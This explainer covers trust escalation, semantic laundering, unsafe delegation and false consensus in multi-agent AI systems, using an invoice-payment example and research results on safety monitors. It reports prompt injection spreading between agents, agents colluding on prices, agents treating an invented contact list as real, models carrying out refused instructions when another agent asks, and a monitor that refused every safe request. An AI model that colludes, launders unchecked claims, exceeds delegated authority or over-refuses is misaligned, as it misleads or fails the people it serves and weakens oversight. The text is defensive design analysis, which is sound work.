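# Trust escalation, inter-agent permissions and false consensus in multi-agent AI systems

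## How AI agents delegate to and check one another

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents in which each agent can affect what the others do or know. Most such agents today run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and organisations use them to write software, process documents and answer customers. When a task passes through several agents, each has to rely on the others to some degree. For example, an agent may act on a fact that another reported, make a payment that another requested, or approve the result of another's work. The system's safety therefore depends on how much each agent trusts what the others send, and the level of trust can be wrong even when every agent does its own job roughly as its designers intended.

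### Agents, handoffs and principals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model inside a software loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer), the model receives the result, and the loop starts again. A program that produces one answer and stops is not an agent under this definition.

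An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Agents pass work to one another through handoffs, which can be messages, summaries or files. Dividing work this way can improve results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an orchestrator running its older Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the lighter Claude Sonnet 4, beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation of research tasks.

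Teams have since grown much larger. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The helpers claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, so many handoffs were entries with no particular recipient, which another agent would find later. Checking was unusually easy because the helpers wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody had to take a helper's word that a proof was correct.

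Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which 45 agents reviewed one another's findings and a separate arbiter agent used its own judgement to decide which findings were both valid and new.

Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted said deliberate teamwork between agents was still rare outside coding in mid-2026. In a typical customer-facing system, one agent routed a query to a specialist and passed along the entire original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Misunderstandings are more likely when the agent passes along a summary instead, and they can do more harm when the receiving agent can do things the sending agent cannot.

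Every agent should act on the authority of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people whose interests matter but who cannot give it orders. A supplier who emails an invoice deserves fair treatment, but the email is not an order to pay. An orchestrator's position is less obvious because it constantly instructs its sub-agents, but any authority those instructions carry comes from the principal behind it.

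### Why everything arrives as text

A language model takes in one long sequence, mostly of text, which can include the developer's rules, the user's request, a web page the agent has opened and a note from another agent. The model separates commands from data less firmly than conventional software can. A well-built database, for example, treats a customer's name as a name, whatever words it contains. In a language model's input, the sentence "the user has approved this payment" reads the same whether the user wrote it, an email contained it or another agent inferred it.

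Developers try to use labels to show models which instructions to follow. The Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models behave, gives every message one of five roles: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool (OpenAI, 2024). *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the 2024 wording, which by default treats quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, so the model should not obey instructions it finds there. The later version gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher-authority instructions override lower ones (OpenAI, 2025).

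The 2024 list has no role for another agent, so a developer who connects two agents has to put the first agent's message under one of the existing labels. A message labelled "user" is treated as a human request, while one labelled "tool" is treated as untrusted data. The labels don't guarantee this treatment, because the model learns in training to give a developer's text more weight than a tool's, and it can fail to do so.

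The labels are also lost in processing. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, point out that a model's layers mix all their inputs together, so no tag remains to show which source a piece of data came from. When the model then writes a summary for the next agent, that agent receives new text with a new label.

### An invoice and four agents

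In the example used throughout, a user at a company authorises payment of one invoice, up to $2,000, and four agents handle the job.

| Party | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agents' final report | Authorise one payment of up to $2,000 |
| Intake agent | Email | Extract and pass on the invoice details |
| Ledger agent | The company's accounts | Report what the company owes and has paid |
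| Payment agent | Requests from the other agents | Pay up to $10,000 |
| Reviewer agent | The other agents' reports | Approve or refuse the payment |

The two limits differ because the payment agent serves many users, and somebody set its limit high enough for the largest bills it normally handles. The bank or the payment software enforces that $10,000 limit. The user's $2,000 limit applies only to this task, and it exists only as words in a message unless someone builds a way to carry it along with the task.

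Suppose the payment agent receives a message, apparently from the ledger agent, stating that the company owes a supplier $1,800. Authentication establishes who sent a message, and a digital signature could show that this one came from the ledger agent. Authorisation establishes whether the rules permit the action, and the user's grant covers one invoice of that size. But the company may have paid the bill last month. Finding out requires checking the accounts or a delivery record, or calling the supplier, because a signature doesn't show that the message is true. It is also possible that the message is genuine and the company does owe $7,000, but the user has not authorised the payment.

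A model cannot confirm who sent a message just by reading it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude typically can't verify who it is speaking with, so the software around the model has to establish identity.

### Three ways the payment can go wrong

Trust escalation occurs when passing between agents gives a claim, message or agent more credibility or standing than its evidence or authority supports. Suppose an intake agent reads an email saying that a supplier has moved to a new bank account. The agent's summary simply gives the new number as the supplier's account. The ledger agent finds nothing in the books to contradict it and reports "no discrepancy", which the reviewer agent takes as confirmation. Nobody has phoned the supplier and the only evidence is still one email, but the claim now looks like an established fact backed by two agents.

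Something similar happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

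The literature has no standard term for "trust escalation". *OpenKedge* (2026), a proposal for governing the changes that agents make, uses "escalating inter-agent trust" to mean agents relying on one another more, which speeds up their work but also exposes them to laundered instructions and excess authority. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which higher trust improves task success but also increases over-exposure and "authorization drift". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) covers related problems under "Trust Exploitation" and "Identity and Provenance". Here, trust escalation means that a claim gains more standing than its support justifies. This is narrower than a general rise in trust, since agents can be right to trust one another a great deal.

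Delegation is unsafe when an agent uses authority that the requester never had. Suppose the intake agent finds an invoice for $7,400 and tells the payment agent that the user wants to pay it. The payment agent checks the amount against its own limit of $10,000 instead of the limit in the user's grant, and pays. In security, this is called a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request that the requester had no authority to make. Paying a second invoice for $900 would also exceed the user's grant, which covered only one. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation can widen authority when there are no explicit rules for how limits pass from agent to agent.

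False consensus means that several agents agree on the same wrong conclusion and reinforce one another in it. Suppose the supplier sends an old invoice again under a new number. The intake agent reads it as a new bill, the ledger agent finds no payment under that number, and the reviewer agent reads both reports and approves. Their agreement may be much weaker evidence than the three separate checks the user takes it for, either because similar models tend to make the same mistakes or because later agents deferred to earlier ones. The company pays twice even if the bill is well under $2,000 and the payment agent stays within its authority, so a credential stating the user's limit, which would have stopped the $7,400 payment, would not prevent this error.

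### Injection, collusion and ordinary error

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. In a group the attack can spread, because one compromised agent's messages become the next agent's input. An instruction planted in an email could cause any of the failures in the invoice example, but all of them can also happen without an attack. Agents in the AI Village searched for a list that did not exist, though nobody had attacked them, and a supplier who resends an old invoice may just be disorganised.

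*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses injection to test a system's design. It counts a multi-agent system as well governed only if an agent whose output an attacker completely controls still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. The designer assumes that the attack has worked and asks what the payment agent could then do. For the invoice, the answer should be one payment of at most $2,000. This is a demanding standard for permissions, but it doesn't ensure that what the agents report is true, so a deceived team can still pay the wrong account within the limit.

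Collusion is coordination that the principals, or the rules of the setting, do not allow. Anthropic's researchers put between three and eight agents into a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. They coordinated because it was profitable, not because they had misjudged the market. Anderson describes real cases of agents coordinating when they should have worked independently in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

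*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Trust escalation, unsafe passing of permissions and false consensus are closest to miscoordination, because they can all arise among agents that share a single goal. False consensus can look like collusion from outside, since both can produce matching answers, but in false consensus every agent may be trying to get the answer right.

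An ordinary error that agents pass on is harder to distinguish from trust escalation. Suppose the intake agent misreads $1,260 as $1,620, the other agents use the figure, and the supplier receives $360 too much. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as its input. The agents have repeated the wrong figure but haven't made it look better supported than it was. Trust escalation begins if the ledger agent relabels the figure "verified amount" without checking it.

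The two faults overlap, since accepting an unchecked figure already means trusting it to some degree, and many real cases will contain both. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. Reading invoices more accurately would fix the misread digit, but the unearned "verified" calls for provenance, a record of where a claim came from and what anyone has done to verify it.

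### Grounds for trusting another agent

Agents should still trust some of what other agents tell them. If a payment agent had to reread every email and audit the accounts itself, delegation would save no work. Reid and colleagues distinguish trust, a stance that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, the property that justifies it. They give three grounds for trust: direct knowledge, a third party's assurance, and inference from past behaviour.

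When one organisation runs the whole team, it has direct knowledge of the agents. The company that set up the ledger agent knows which model it runs on, which accounts it can read and who may change its instructions. This is a good reason to accept that the agent is what it appears to be, but a weaker reason to accept any particular report from it, since a familiar agent can misread an invoice as easily as an unfamiliar one.

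When agents belong to different organisations, a third party can vouch for them. For example, if the supplier's agent sends invoices through an online marketplace, the marketplace could confirm which company is behind the agent and hold that company to common rules. This assurance covers only what the marketplace has checked, so confirming the supplier's identity does not confirm that the bill is correct. Often no suitable third party exists. Ko and colleagues observe that agents from separate organisations may have no authority in common, and then cannot readily verify one another's identities or credentials.

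Past behaviour can fill some of that gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold the delegator sets for each task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. Under the paper's scheme, low-trust agents face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while high-reputation agents work with minimal intervention.

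An agent or its owner can also manufacture a track record. Reid and colleagues regard inference from behaviour as easily manipulated. An agent could, for example, make fifty small payments on time so that a large one escapes review. Even an honest record may not transfer to other tasks, because a ledger agent that has matched hundreds of routine invoices has not shown how well it handles foreign currencies. Many agents have no record at all. Anthropic notes that they enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

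These are all reasons to trust a source, but Anthropic points out that people also judge a claim by how well it fits what they already know. An agent with access to the accounts could do the same. It should double-check an $1,800 invoice from a supplier that has never billed more than $300, no matter who forwarded it.

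## How unverified claims gain credibility between agents

In the invoice example, a supplier's new account number came from an email, and two agents later seemed to have confirmed it, although nobody had added any evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this pattern semantic laundering. A claim with little support passes through an interface that the system trusts, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as an observation.

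The claim may well be true, since suppliers do change banks. This is how laundering differs from hallucination, where a model makes up something false. Laundering happens when the system treats an unverified claim as verified, even if the claim is true.

### Warrant and three kinds of tool

The account rests on a definition of warrant, a philosopher's term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Romanchuk and Bondar write it as

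warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

where P is a claim, O is the set of observations behind it, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to P. For the claim that the company owes $1,800, O might contain an order, a delivery record and a list of past payments, and I might be a subtraction. A step between agents increases warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. A validated rule is one whose correctness somebody has established independently, such as a piece of mathematics or a verified algorithm. A language model's reasoning does not qualify, however good it is.

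Laundering happens when a weakly supported claim crosses a boundary and is then treated as strongly supported, although no step added an observation or a validated rule. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a tool called "risk_expert" to assess a task. The tool is a wrapper around another language model, but the surrounding software gives its reply the same label as a database result, and the agent reasons from it as if it had looked something up.

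To prevent this, Romanchuk and Bondar would have designers sort tools into three classes.

| Class | What the tool does | In the invoice example | Can its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of the world | A query to the company's accounts | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by a fixed procedure | Adding up the unpaid bills | Yes |
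| Generator | Produces new claims with a model | An agent's opinion that an invoice looks genuine | No |

The ledger agent's database query was an observation, but its statement "no discrepancy" is text generated by a language model. A later agent cannot tell from that statement alone what the ledger agent looked up, so it also needs the query and the result.

The observer class is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a database returns whatever somebody put into it. The empty file in the AI Village existed, but it was not evidence for the contact list. If the intake agent copies the new account number into the supplier register, the ledger agent's next query will return a generator's claim labelled as an observer's result. In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, an observer's result receives strong warrant only if it is also "confirmed", so the reliability of that warrant depends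 heavily on who is allowed to confirm the result.

### The self-licensing argument

Romanchuk and Bondar go on to argue that ordinary agent systems cannot avoid justifying claims in a circle. They call this the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, and it has three premises:

1. The system treats what agents write and what tools return as interchangeable claims of the same type.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
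3. The system gives each claim a status (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse), and text from language models can influence that status.

Suppose the intake agent claims that an invoice is genuine and calls an "expert" tool. The tool passes the claim to a second model, which agrees. The system accepts the reply as an observation and uses it to settle the status of the original claim. But the reply is also a model's claim, so the system has in effect vouched for itself. They argue that a stronger second model would not help, because it would still be generating claims. They limit this result to designs that meet the premises, and they consider such designs the dominant pattern.

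Current systems only partly treat agent and tool outputs as interchangeable. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, separates assistants from tools. However, a database and a second model would both count as tools, and the rule against obeying tool outputs does not specify how far the model should believe them.

The premise that every tool result becomes an observation depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the code. Common software adds each result to the agent's context in the same way, but a model can still doubt what is in its context. Designers can also make the premise false. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that a system avoids the problem if it labels generators and keeps their output out of the observations.

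Model text can influence a claim's status in any team with a reviewer agent, but influence alone does not make a justification circular. An audit is not circular just because two accountants both give opinions. A justification is circular if the claim is used to support itself, as when a reviewer approves an invoice because the summary labels it "verified", and the summary labels it "verified" because the reviewer approved it. In the expert-tool case, the second model could have rejected the claim, and its answer depends partly on its own knowledge and reasoning, which the first model did not supply.

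Going from "same type" to "circular" requires the further assumption that a model's judgement can never be a reason to believe anything. Romanchuk and Bondar build this assumption into their definition of warrant. They call their position anti-internalist, meaning that a claim's standing comes only from its connection to observations and admissible rules, not from how coherent or confident the reasoning is. Reliabilists would disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), they think that any adequate account of justification has to mention how reliable the process behind a belief is. On that view, a verdict from a process that is usually right can support a claim, and people can measure whether a particular model is usually right.

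Relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable is circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that this problem seems to have no completely satisfactory solution. A company would be reasoning in a simple version of this circle if it trusted its reviewer agent because the agent reported that it was accurate. The company can easily avoid this by testing the agent on old invoices for which the company already knows the answer.

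### What a second model can add

A second model most clearly adds evidence when it gathers some itself, for example by rerunning a test. The test result is a new observation, even by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition.

But the test has to be relevant to the claim. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied programs that language models had written to simulate processes such as loan applications. People use these programs to answer what-if questions, and the usual check is whether a program reproduces the recorded history. One program passed this check perfectly while ignoring how long each applicant took to fill in a form. It assumed one day for everyone, which matched the records. For an applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a full day late.

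The researchers built a library called Vouch, which runs small tests aimed at the particular change in each question. Programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 277 wrong answers. The history check missed 207 of them and Vouch missed 5, but Vouch also declined 7.1% of the correct answers. People had written the tests for each kind of change beforehand, so the results support using well-aimed tests more than they support using models as testers.

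Model judges that can test an answer often don't. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues let model judges run the program before deciding whether to trust an answer, but Haiku ran it for only 41.8% of the answers it judged, and Sonnet for 11 out of 50. They judged the rest by reading. When Haiku had to accept as many answers as Vouch did, 1.4% of those it accepted were wrong, compared with none of Vouch's. A reviewer agent with access to the company's accounts may therefore approve a claim without opening them, so the system should check the log of tool calls before counting that approval as a check.

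Consulting a record works in much the same way. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compares two ways to judge whether an agent finished its task. A program that read the application's actual state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge working from what was visible on screen agreed on 95. On screen, for example, two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look as if they are in two cells. Model judges can also consult records, as in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), where the judge can use a search tool to look up how a software function behaves before it scores an explanation of code. In the invoice example, the reviewer could look up the delivery record, which would be new evidence unless someone had created that record from the invoice.

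A second model can also find a flaw without looking anything up. Suppose the reviewer notices that the lines of an invoice add up to $1,260, not the stated total of $1,620. Arithmetic is a validated rule and anyone can redo the sum, so the objection is valid no matter who raised it, as with the Lean proofs.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this kind of review on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. One review by the original model in a fresh session and one by a top-tier model from another developer together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. Song could not tell whether the gain came from using a different model or a more capable one, and only transcriptions of the original model's reviews survive, not its raw output. Still, a person can check each planted error that a reviewer finds.

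That leaves the bare verdict, where the second model reads the claim and replies that it looks right. This adds no observation and no checkable step, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition it adds nothing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found otherwise. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers, from Sudoku to social science. One model solved a problem, and another read the solution and accepted or rejected it. They measured the benefit as

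verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gain would be zero, however confident it sounded.

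Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different family of models, and the smallest when a model checked its own work. More accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had produced. So a verdict can be evidence, but it is weaker if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging.

These were mostly problems that a model could solve by reasoning. But an email alone can't establish whether a supplier has really changed banks, so a reviewer that has only the email can at most judge whether it looks fraudulent. Romanchuk and Bondar's warning applies most strongly in cases like this, where two models agree about a fact that neither can check.

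A system should therefore record a model's approval as a judgement, not an observation, and weight it by the judge's accuracy on cases with known answers. It does not follow that model judges are structurally unsound, as Romanchuk and Bondar conclude for systems that do not label their sources. Recording approvals as judgements would also help an auditor who asks why the company paid a bill. In the systems Romanchuk and Bondar criticise, the only explanation on record is that "the expert tool recommended it".

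### What happens when a handoff loses the doubt

Even an agent that knows its claim is uncertain may not pass that uncertainty on. Suppose the intake agent finds two account numbers in an email thread and is only slightly more confident in one. It has to put one in the payment request, and the next agent receives the same digits it would have received if there had been no doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss and adds that the format can make the problem worse, because a neat data field looks validated and a complete tool call looks ready to run.

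In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured what happens when a warning that nobody has verified an authorisation is lost. The experiment needs no attacker, because an agent labels the claim as unverified when passing it on, and ordinary software drops the label while shortening the text.

Hu asked models acting as safety monitors to approve or refuse 56 requests. Forty were risky, meaning they were acceptable only with verified authorisation. One of these was to approve a $9,800 vendor invoice that had no matching purchase order. The other 16 were safe, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Each request came in four versions that differed only in the accompanying note. The table lists the notes and how often two of the monitors approved the risky requests with each.

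| Condition | Note | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about authorisation | 24% | 75% |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | 5% | 9% |
| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" | 60% | 98% |
| Explicitly verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" | 61% | 98% |

The main measure is the status-loss effect,

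Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible

where p_lost is the approval rate with the marker gone and p_visible is the rate with the marker in place. It comes to 55 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 89 for Qwen2.5-14B. (For models whose weights are public, Hu used the average probability that the model gave to the answer "approve", and for the others the share of approvals over five attempts.) Both monitors also approved the bare claim about as often as the verified one. Once the warning had gone, they treated an unsupported statement as if somebody had checked it.

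The marker-lost note drops both "Planner-Agent asserts that" and "unverified", so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate test of wording, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky requests with the label "requester-reported" and 16% with "unverified". For that model at least, naming the source reduced approvals much less than stating that nobody had checked the claim.

Hu tested eleven models, and only five clearly responded to a label marking a claim as unverified. The others mostly approved the requests anyway. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of risky requests with no claim of authorisation, and 99% when the note claimed authorisation but labelled it unverified. Losing the label makes little difference to a monitor like this, because it approves nearly all the requests even when the label is there.

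Nine of the eleven models were also small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were lightweight. Hu did not test the strongest models as monitors, and they may do better. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did label the summaries and memory notes according to whether the warning had survived. They agreed on 56 of 60 summaries, whereas two small Qwen models given the memory notes agreed little more often than chance would predict. But a model can spot a missing warning more easily when it has been told to look for one.

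Hu then checked how often ordinary processing loses the warning. Summarisers lost it completely in 10–13% of 60 summaries. Memory compressors, which shorten notes for an agent to store and reuse, lost it in 36–90% of their notes, depending on the model.

In the full pipeline, one model summarised the claim, another compressed the summary into a memory note, and a third made the decision. The marker-visible figures here come from the same test.

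| Monitor | Risky requests approved, marker visible | Risky requests approved, after the pipeline | Safe requests refused, marker visible | Safe requests refused, after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The columns on safe requests matter as much as the ones on risky requests. With the marker in place, Qwen2.5-14B refused every request, including the calendar entry. The marker made it more cautious but no better at telling safe requests from risky ones. A company whose payment agent refused every routine bill would probably switch the check off.

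A better summariser only partly solved the problem. When Hu replaced the small summariser with one that kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases instead of 59%, the monitors still approved 43–48% of risky requests. The new summaries tended to state the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorisation. Wording and length also changed, so the missing label cannot explain the whole rise in approvals. Putting a tag back at the end of the 15 notes that had lost their warning cut approval by 15–27 points, but approval stayed far above its original level.

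### Why an instruction to distrust unverified claims worked unevenly

As a possible fix, Hu instructed six models acting as the monitor to count an authorisation only if somebody had verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. With this instruction, the status-loss effect disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests, even when the note stated that their authorisation was verified.

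Hu's explanation is that any text-based repair depends on how each model reads text. The instruction requires the monitor to refuse a bare claim but still accept a verified one. Llama seems to have interpreted it as a reason to refuse more often, whether or not a claim was verified. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B would make sense if the model applied the rule only when the word "unverified" appeared, but Hu did not test this.

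Even a monitor that followed the instruction perfectly could not recover information that an earlier step had removed. If the summariser drops both "verified" and "unverified", legitimate and illegitimate requests reach the monitor as the same sentence, and the monitor has to approve both or refuse both. Hu also instructed the summariser to preserve the verification status, which removed the effect with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but only reduced it with the Qwen models.

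### Provenance as a structured field

Hu recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as structured data that the monitor can read directly. Hu did not build such a system, but a small test showed that the format alone is not enough. Hu put the status in a JSON field and passed it through a summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in 85–88% of cases, compared with 20–25% when it was in ordinary prose, but Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in only 10% of cases in JSON and 100% in prose. Because a model can drop anything it is free to rewrite, ordinary software has to copy the field unchanged at each handoff, without passing it through the models.

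For the supplier's new account number, the record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier has moved to a new bank account |
| Source | One email; sender's identity not confirmed |
| Extracted by | Intake agent (generator) |
| Checks so far | None |
| Status | Unverified |

The agents can still summarise the email freely, because the record is passed along separately. When the ledger agent reports "no discrepancy", the software leaves the first record unchanged and opens a second one for the separate claim that the accounts contain nothing inconsistent with the email, with the ledger query attached. The software records the reviewer's approval as a model's judgement. Only certain events can change the status to "verified", such as an employee phoning the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived. The payment software checks the status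 and holds any payment to a new account until it changes, regardless of the payment agent's output.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's long-term memory. The system stores raw evidence, search cues and factual claims as separate kinds of entry, and treats a claim as fact only if evidence supports it. It outperformed existing memory systems on two benchmarks, especially on questions that required keeping track of sources.

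If the supplier's agent sends the account number, the record has to pass between companies. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose a shared record that separately tracks who issued a statement, whether anyone has altered it, whether the receiving company's policy accepts it, and whether the evidence is sufficient for the decision. Each party can add entries but cannot overwrite old ones, so if the two companies give conflicting accounts of a payment, both remain visible.

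A status field could also reduce the number of safe requests that are refused, because software can respond to "unverified" by ordering the missing check. Shi and colleagues argue that a handoff should specify the kind of doubt, so that the next component can decide whether to verify, retry or ask for clarification. A phone call is needed when a payment account has changed, but not for a routine bill payable to an account the company has used for years.

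This approach depends on who can write to the record. If the intake agent can mark its own claims as verified, unverified claims will still gain credibility, only now through a database. An employee who calls the number printed in a fraudulent email will log a real phone call that doesn't verify the claim. Agents can also reword a claim so that the software no longer recognises it and can't attach its record. Treating any claim without a record as unverified is the cautious default, but it will delay some legitimate payments for checks that somebody has already done.

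## When agents defer to other agents

The payment agent might read "please pay this invoice today" in a message from the user, in the invoice itself, or in a message from the ledger agent. If it is more willing to pay because the ledger agent sent the request, it is deferring to another agent. That is reasonable if the ledger agent has checked the accounts, but dangerous if it has only repeated an email. In security tests on models from mid-2025, models that had refused a harmful instruction from a user or a document carried it out when another agent asked.

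At least three things could produce this behaviour. Training may have disposed the model to believe other AI systems. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may tell it to cooperate with its teammates. Or the system may not check who sent a message, so the model acts on any text that looks like a legitimate request. A developer needs to know which cause applies, because a new system prompt will not remove a trained disposition, and sender checks are still necessary even with a better model.

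### The same words from different senders

One way to test whether models tend to defer to other agents is to keep a message fixed and change only its label. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions and the evidence needed to answer them, then added a message from another agent. Across 2,667 cases that a model could solve alone, the message turned 297 correct answers (11%) into wrong ones. The rate reached 32% for the worst pairing of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers audited, the model had copied the message's wrong answer.

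They then relabelled the teammate's message as "unverified tool output" or removed the label. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up correct answers varied by less than five percentage points across these conditions. Explicitly instructing the models to put the evidence first did not reduce the rate either. These models deferred to what the message claimed, and attributing it to a teammate had little or no additional effect.

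Other labels do have an effect. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models tested on arithmetic adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a tool than to a user. Developers who connect two agents therefore face a tradeoff, because labelling one agent's message as tool output should make the receiving model less likely to obey instructions in it but may make the model more likely to believe its factual claims.

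An agent's response also depends on how the sender is described. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B identical messages from senders with different descriptions. The sender's track record influenced the model more than the sender's status, and a professor with a poor record influenced it less than a sender with no description. This is a sensible way to weigh testimony if the description is true. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to comply with an unsafe request when the requester outranked them, which is harder to defend.

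Some evidence also suggests that models are slightly biased against peers. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that models rated a proposed answer a little higher when the prompt said they had written it themselves than when it named another assistant, though they corrected every wrong answer in both conditions. Together, these experiments show that models often accept a claim because it is in their context, and that hints about the sender's reliability or rank can make them give it more or less weight. They don't support a general rule that models trust other agents more than they trust anyone else.

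### The Trust Paradox

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of trust between agents, varied the prompt. It paired a custodian agent, which held sensitive information, with a seeker agent that wanted help. For example, a seeker preparing a budget might need a project team's staff costs. The custodian could answer with the total payroll or with a list of names and salaries. The study defined the Minimum Necessary Information as the least disclosure that would complete the task.

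They set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The prompts expressed the two extremes in sentences such as "You don't trust Jay at all" and "You trust Jay very much". They ran 1,488 conversations, which they called interaction chains, over 19 scenarios set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a colony on Mars. Two measures summarised the results:

Over-Exposure Rate (OER) = chains that disclosed more than the minimum ÷ all chains

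Authorization Drift (AD) = Σ w(τ) × (OER(τ) − mean OER)²

Here τ is the trust level and w(τ) is its weight, usually one third. AD is therefore the variance of the exposure rate across the three trust levels. It is zero if trust makes no difference to disclosure.

The first table compares four models running in AgentScope, one of the software frameworks that pass messages between agents.

| Model | OER, low trust | OER, default | OER, high trust | AD |
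|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

Every model disclosed more as trust rose. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was the most sensitive to the change. The second table compares different frameworks, all using DeepSeek as the model.

| Framework | OER, low trust | OER, default | OER, high trust | AD as published |
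|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | 0.120 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.0268 |
| AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.0068 |
| LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.0296 |

AutoGen disclosed the most at every trust level but changed the least between levels, so a low AD does not mean that a system is safe. AD also counts improvements as drift, as in one AutoGen scenario where exposure fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at high trust. The published AD for LangGraph also looks wrong. Applying the formula to its three averages gives about 0.009, which would make LangGraph much less sensitive than AgentScope, but Xu and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive of the three systems.

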